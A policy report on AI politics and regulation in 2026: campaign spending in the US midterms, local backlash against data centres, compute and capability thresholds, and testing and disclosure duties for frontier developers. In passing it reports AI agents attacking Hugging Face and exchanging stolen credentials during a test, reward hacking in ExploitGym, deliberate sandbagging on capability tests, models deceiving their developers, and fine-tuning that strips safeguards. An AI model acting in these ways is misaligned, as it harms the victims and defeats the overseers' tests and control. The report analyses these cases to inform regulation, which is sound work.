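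| Financial Express | Independent expenditures by pro-AI groups, from third-quarter filings; no nonprofit money | Not totalled | Over $29 million |

NDTV Profit's total for the industry is nearly double Gage's. Spending outside federal races probably explains part of the difference. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, and Build American AI spent over $5 million on issue advertisements in three states. Those sums leave most of the gap unexplained. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* relays a TechCrunch report that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the tracker, whose total for the whole industry side over the entire campaign is only slightly higher.

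In both counts that separate the two sides, supporters of regulation outspent the industry, even though Leading the Future had raised more than Public First Action. Neither network came close to the year's biggest political spenders, Fairshake ($166 million) and Elon Musk (more than $445 million).

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Two-fifths of the money in Sledge's count, $21.3 million, went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature, had written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for AI. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. He was far from leading the race then, and Weigel thought the attack helped him because he could campaign as the candidate the industry feared.

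Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%, according to HR NEWS. Leading the Future's network had spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of what others spent to support him range from $13.2 million in HR NEWS, which counts only the Public First network, to $19 million in Ynet, which counts supporters of regulation in general.

It is hard to say that industry money beat Bores, because more AI money supported him than opposed him. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Bores's four-point loss in a crowded race doesn't show whether the attack lost him votes or won him some by making him famous.

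The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

### What the money bought

Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in late October, so it had not run out of money. Unpopularity cannot be the whole explanation, because Public First, whose cause was popular, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Leading the Future's own explanation, which would account for both networks' restraint,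 is that money works better in primaries, where candidates are less well known and have not settled their views on AI.

In the main exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. A group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement saying that data centres were bankrolling her campaign, and she lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

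Both sides have published impressive election records, but these are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost. However, it was a very good year for Democrats, and Financial Express reports that AI-sceptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Most of their targets might have lost anyway. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, is better evidence that the groups had some effect.

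Leading the Future's money did not reliably win candidates' agreement. Donalds won in Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But the industry may not need many allies, because a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. A few well-placed opponents can stop or weaken it, so Public First needs far more support to get a law passed than Leading the Future needs to block one.

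### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres gave voters a way to act on AI locally, and they became a new campaign issue. According to Ynet, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Another 387 attacked the big technology companies directly. In total, the advertisements cost over $103 million, more than the $72.3 million that Gage gives for all the AI-focused super PACs.

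Electricity bills were an issue a year earlier. *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Democrats in Georgia unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities. The main power company had raised its rates six times in two years, and a typical household was paying $175 a month. Data centres are only part of the cause of high bills, as analysts also blame the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires.

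A year later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Candidates who had campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. The Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but in 2026, before the vote, public pressure led him to announce that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state kept issuing some permits until an advocacy group found out. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium.

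Voters also decided directly on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local measures in 10 states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. A later count in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, shows that the industry lost 44 of 45 votes.

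These results don't fully represent national opinion. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that their terms varied widely. Some banned construction, others changed zoning or required approval for new projects, and a few were only advisory. Even so, local voters rarely oppose an industry so consistently, and these votes are the clearest case in 2026 of public opposition leading to official limits.

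The limits may do little to slow the technology, though. The Center for AI Safety, which supports strong rules on AI development, argues that companies will move their projects to other states or countries. Engineers can also improve models without more computing power.

### Did AI decide votes?

The most quoted figure of the election comes from an NBC News exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI was a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called the issue "crucial" and 33% called it a "major" factor.

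They say the question was about data centres, whereas Gage and several other sources say it was about "AI and data centers". Either way, the 56% could include people worried only about water or electricity, so the figure does not show that most voters cared about frontier models. The answers also do not show whose vote changed.

The Center for AI Safety reports that more people named other issues: government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. Similarly, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. American networks have traditionally shared their exit-poll interviews, so the CBS result may not independently confirm the finding.

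In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults. They found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans, and asked people to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was harm to the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%) and distrust of AI and its industry (13%), while 10% mentioned utility costs.

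Opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. That suggests the issue helped Democrats, but the causation could partly run the other way, since people often adopt the positions of candidates they already like. AI probably added to a Democratic victory that had other main causes, though the number of seats it changed isn't known.

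Some of the election's winners want limits on AI. The new members of the House include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws. ميللر and موريس report in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* (in Arabic) that Yassamin Ansari, a re-elected Democrat from Arizona, wants her party to stop advanced AI development and ban superintelligence from its first day in power. Democrats have also promised to make technology executives testify under oath. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so by early December the election had produced promises on frontier models but no federal law.

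### The charge that the alarm is manufactured

Critics of the campaign for regulation say that its funders created the fear it relies on. Eastman said this about the September marches, citing the T-shirts and marching robots. Such props show that someone organised and paid for a protest, which is true of most protests, but they are not evidence that the marchers were insincere.

A more serious version concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A large developer can afford lawyers, safety tests and reports that a small rival cannot, so it may gain from rules that sound strict. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, was still worried after the election about capture by the top AI companies. Anthropic's gifts give the suspicion some support. The company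 supplied half of Public First Action's money while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it has a commercial interest in how the government regulates its competitors.

Carson, the co-founder of Public First, replies that the election proved there was genuine American opposition to the whole AI project, as Miller and Morris report. He is not neutral, but other evidence supports his view. Pollsters with no stake in AI policy found the same wish for regulation as the campaigners did. Opinion of AI was already falling before most of the money arrived. The voters who rejected data centres mostly talked about water, noise and bills, which are not the safety donors' main concerns. The industry also paid for a large opposing campaign, so if money alone could create public opinion, the public should have ended up more divided than it did.

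Donors may well have had considerable influence over which AI regulations people demand, even if the public's anger is real. They can pay for lobbyists, draft bills and candidates that turn a vague dislike of AI into a particular demand, such as testing frontier models before release.

Whether the warnings are true doesn't depend on who benefits from them. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did happen. The risk of regulatory capture depends more on a rule's terms than on who sponsors it. A costly duty on every developer would burden small ones most, while a duty that applies only above a high threshold would fall mainly on the largest companies, including Anthropic.

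## Which systems count as powerful enough to limit

Lawmakers have to decide what to measure before they can set a threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and an effect threshold on the harm it has caused or could cause.

The EU's AI Act uses all three. It says a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text that includes amendments up to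 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

California set its threshold ten times higher. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the law as enacted that September, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update that definition. The law is meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not cover models below the 10²⁶ threshold, even if they could cause that much harm.

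*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Regulators have used compute as a stand-in for capability.

| Test | What it covers well | What it misses | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large, expensive models, even before training starts | Efficient small models, and heavy computation after training | The developer; cloud companies could check some of it |
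| Capability | Dangerous abilities, however the developer achieved them | Abilities that testers did not look for or could not bring out | The developer, or outsiders with access, once the model exists |
| Effect | Harm from any model, including an ordinary one in wide use | Actual harm comes too late for prevention; possible harm is a matter of judgement | Developers know how many people use a model; victims and authorities see the damage |

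### Estimating training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

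C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large language models of the usual design. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

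This model is 20% over the EU's line but used only about an eighth of the compute needed to reach California's. To reach 10²⁶, its developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens, or make both the model and the dataset nearly three times larger. Some real models also fall between the two lines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts the main training run of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

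Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. If the example model had a trillion parameters in total, with 100 billion active at a time, counting them all would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and put the model over both thresholds.

A developer can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of that speed, training the example model takes about 35 days. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could therefore be as low as 0.84 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU threshold.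 That error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and California, but it could determine whether a model close to either threshold exceeds it.

### Why a fixed number ages

Compute has a practical advantage over the other tests because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. Erben and colleagues think that a developer could be sure one to three weeks before the main training run that it would cross the threshold. They also cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which is far less than a leading model costs but enough that a student or a small charity won't cross the threshold by accident.

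However, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, more models cross it over time, including some that are no longer near the frontier. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, in 20 months. Second, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some capable models stay below the threshold.

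Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that regulators might have the staff to examine. A government that wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a measure called "effective compute", which adjusts for these improvements. But Erben and colleagues call the experiments needed to measure them prohibitively expensive.

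### What capability and effect mean in practice

A capability test gives a model tasks and scores the results, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. A rule can then set a fixed threshold, as the companies' safety frameworks typically do, or one relative to other models. The EU's threshold is relative, and the European Commission expects it to move as the most advanced models improve. A model could therefore lose its "high-impact" status because others had overtaken it, even if it was as dangerous as before.

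Effect can mean recorded damage, forecast damage or a simpler indicator such as the number of users. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a "reach trigger" for the EU, under which developers would report how widely people use their models. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that widespread use may influence society on a large scale. Reach suits problems such as unreliable public information better than extreme risk, since one user may be enough to misuse a model to make a weapon. OpenAI's agents had no public users when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A Swiss parliamentary motion also uses capabilities and effects to define its scope.

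### Four hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a company uses the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to write 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 10-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Writing the text only requires running the teacher forward, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company must count both if the text is not public, but it need not count the teacher's own training. The total is 5.2 × 10²³, about 5% of the EU's threshold. The result may differ if a company distils its own model, because the Commission treats whatever a developer builds from one large training run as the same model.

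One reason to leave out the teacher's training is that nobody knows how to calculate how much of it the student has inherited. But the student can inherit considerable ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a very small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. They add that small models still seem less flexible across different subjects. A capability test handles this case best because it would cover a student that kept a dangerous skill and exempt one that lost it.

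**Heavy computation during use can improve a model.** A user can let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference during use. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of a threshold for developers because it mostly happens after release, but they would count it when it is part of training. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 540 times as much computation to search for each training move as to learn from it.

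Capability tests can underestimate a model if the testers make fewer attempts than a real user would. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 1% of attempts. One attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. More attempts take more computation, so a test result means little unless the testers state how much computation they allowed.

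**An open-weight model that others modify.** Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can train it further. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Ordinary modifications use much less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took about 1% of its main training compute. Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, so someone could make it much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties under the one-third rule. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

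California's law has a similar gap, because a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it used the required amount of compute itself. An earlier bill that never became law (California Assembly, *SB 1047*) had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned versions, but a modification that used little compute would have fallen below that too. Regulators could also judge a modified model by how its behaviour has changed, which is the subject of one of six studies the Joint Research Centre (2025) published for the EU. That would address the removal of safeguards, but regulators would still have to find out that the modified version existed.

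**Many modest agents acting together.** Training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000. Testing a single agent may also reveal little about what a group can do, such as the group that attacked Hugging Face. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work together, because they say combining models typically doesn't produce abilities that none of them has. This is reasonable when software picks the best answer from several models, but less convincing when agents exchange stolen credentials for days. But the attack doesn't prove that weak models could do the same, because OpenAI was running some of its most capable models.

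An effect test handles groups of agents more easily because the damage counts regardless of how many agents caused it. California's definition covers harm from a single incident, so the actions of hundreds of copies would count together. The definition would still exclude a swarm made up entirely of models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

### Replacing compute with capability

Critics of compute thresholds think these cases are becoming normal. Ansari says training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, though he would keep it as a first screen. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whose critique Erben and colleagues discuss, argues that the chosen thresholds lack a clear scientific basis and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds that the AI Act began with technology-neutral rules based on how people use a system,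 and that a one-dimensional threshold departs from that approach. A capability threshold is also much closer to the public's concerns, because people fear that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the number of operations used to train it is at best a clue to whether it can.

The main objection is that capability tests are unreliable. Erben and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and that a model may have an ability even if it fails a task meant to test it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for compute thresholds, adds that tests for known dangers do not address unknown ways of failing.

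Developers could also game the tests. Companies normally want high scores to advertise, but they would have a reason to want low ones if high scores brought new restrictions. They could train or prompt a model to underperform, known as sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one they release. Models can also inflate their scores by reward hacking, which agents worked out how to do in ExploitGym.

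Supporters of capability tests can reasonably reply that regulators can standardise the instructions given to the model, compare official results with the company's advertising, and combine many benchmarks so that a developer would have to fake weakness in all of them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations must also show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and it cannot rely on safeguards to do so. If the evidence is poor, the model stays under the stricter rules. This makes a low score much less useful to the developer, but it doesn't address models below the threshold.

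Regulators can test a model before deciding whether to allow its release, but they can't test one that hasn't been trained. To stop a dangerous training run before it begins, they need a measure they can estimate in advance, and compute is the best candidate. Switching entirely to capability thresholds would therefore rule out some of the stricter limits that campaigners want.

Most of the research from 2025 and 2026 favours using both compute and capability as criteria. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. For the next stage, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use test results to adjust the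 compute threshold over time.

This saves effort, but a distilled or modified model can fall below the first filter and never be tested. The EU can legally close this gap by designating such a model, but somebody has to notice the model first, and its developer has little reason to report it.

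## Duties to test and disclose before release

After setting a threshold, lawmakers must decide what developers above it have to do. The mildest limits let a company keep building frontier models if it meets certain conditions. From weakest to strongest, the company may have to publish a safety plan, report incidents, admit outside auditors, submit its model to government testers or wait for official approval. By December 2026 the EU and several American states required some of the weaker conditions by law, while the US federal government still relied mostly on voluntary commitments.

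### What each duty involves

Most of these measures appear in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives. It went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains what developers would have to do.

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety plan covering how it recognises catastrophic risks, protects its model's parameters from theft, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer, large or small, would also publish a report with each new model, describing its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details. Since many companies already publish such plans voluntarily, the main change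 is that a company would break the law by ignoring its own plan. That would give companies a reason to promise very little, so the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

The bill would also require developers to report critical incidents, including theft of a model's parameters, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in a June draft. A short deadline helps only if the company recognises the incident. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, so they would probably not have reported it to a regulator either.

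Under the bill, an independent firm would audit each large developer every year to check whether it had followed its plan. A company with a poor plan could pass this audit, so the biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the plan itself reduces risk enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

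King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement because verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes, which is harder when Congress writes technical standards into law. But the standard verifiers would apply is vague. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with licensing, a ban on misleading reports and an annual study of the verifiers' independence. Using government assessors instead may be simpler. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new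 private industry.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to its model before release, along with details of the model's training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

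The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in a similar framework, in which the government's testers could not block a release at all. It concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test. An agency with too few experts would miss deadlines, and untested models would lawfully reach the public.

Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the NSA did not respond. Requiring approval before release would close that loophole because the developer would have to wait until the government agreed. The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

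Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than a release rule would, because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, as well as its release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

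### The EU's new powers

The EU already enforces most of the weaker duties. Under the AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Developers of open-source models have to do only the last two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

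For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it;
- test the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

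Under the EU's AI Act, a developer does not need permission to release a model. It can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Draft rules described by the law firm CMS would let the Commission's evaluators ask for a model's source code and parameters. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for intentionally or negligently withholding information, even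 if nobody was harmed.

The Commission prefers to talk first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. It began using the mildest of those powers within weeks:

- On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. Arab48 says that the review covered more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing.
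- On 11 September a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had never before raised that possibility in connection with particular incidents.
- On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, which ones had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible.

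Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already described the autumn's information requests as an investigation, which is probably an overstatement. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that such requests always come first and that investigations were still possible. None of these outlets reports that the Commission has fined a developer or recalled a model.

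Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed reports but did not always know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on developers to report their own accidents.

It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. *Article 55* of the Act offers some support for this, because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its release. But that duty applies only to providers of models within the Act's scope, and a court may have to decide whether that includes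 unreleased models.

Staffing could matter as much as the law. According to a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office's planned staff and budget were too small, and it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. These fines are the Act's heaviest, at more than double the maximum for a frontier developer that neglects its risk assessment.

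### State laws and federal promises in the United States

California's SB 53 is the best-known American law on frontier models. Its enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law does not require government testing or approval.

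New York's RAISE Act takes full effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Trahan's office lists SB 315 and the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

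President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary testing scheme. Developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

The administration can also use export controls to stop a model. In the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, probably as part of the same episode. This went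 further than any disclosure law requires, but developers can learn little from export rules about how safe their next model has to be.

The White House Accord of 29 September is a voluntary commitment by six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An honest auditor could still discover a lot, but because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored the findings would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

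Britain has also avoided a binding law. In 2025 its technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill, as Hersey reported. The government instead has the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models. The institute has expertise that a regulator would need, but it cannot demand access to the models, so it needs the developers' cooperation.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
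|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
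| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that choose to take part | Federal agencies | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | The companies and an external auditor | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act, bill as introduced | Frontier developers, in three tiers by size | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
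| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in a year | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |

Daily fines can be small relative to a large company's revenue. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a forum post about the June draft, calculates that a fine of $1 million a day for a year would cost a company with $30 billion in revenue about 1% of that amount. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be nearly two and a half times as large. Several violations at once would raise the American total, but a rich company could still decide that paying is cheaper than complying.

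### Proposals for the next Congress

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have more members who want binding rules. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026), an opinion article in favour of regulation, lists several plans. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants an FDA-style agency to evaluate frontier models before release. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim propose a safety board in the Commerce Department with access to models before release. The article also argues that no other industry lets companies judge the safety of their own products. This is an exaggeration, since American companies can sell most toys and furniture without government approval. Medicines are a closer comparison to AI if one thinks a single bad release could cause a disaster.

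Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would instead define AI systems as products. Under American product liability law, an injured person can often win compensation by proving that a product was defective, without proving that its maker was careless. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two further bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Liability needs no testing agency and leaves companies free to decide how to prevent harm. However, it applies only after someone has been hurt, and a company cannot fully pay damages that exceed its assets, so it is better suited to stolen data than to mass-casualty weapons.

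Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before then. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing.

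Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require testing, disclosure and independent evaluation, according to CNA, citing Politico. The government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and a federal judge would have to agree. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the bill for letting developers pay their evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

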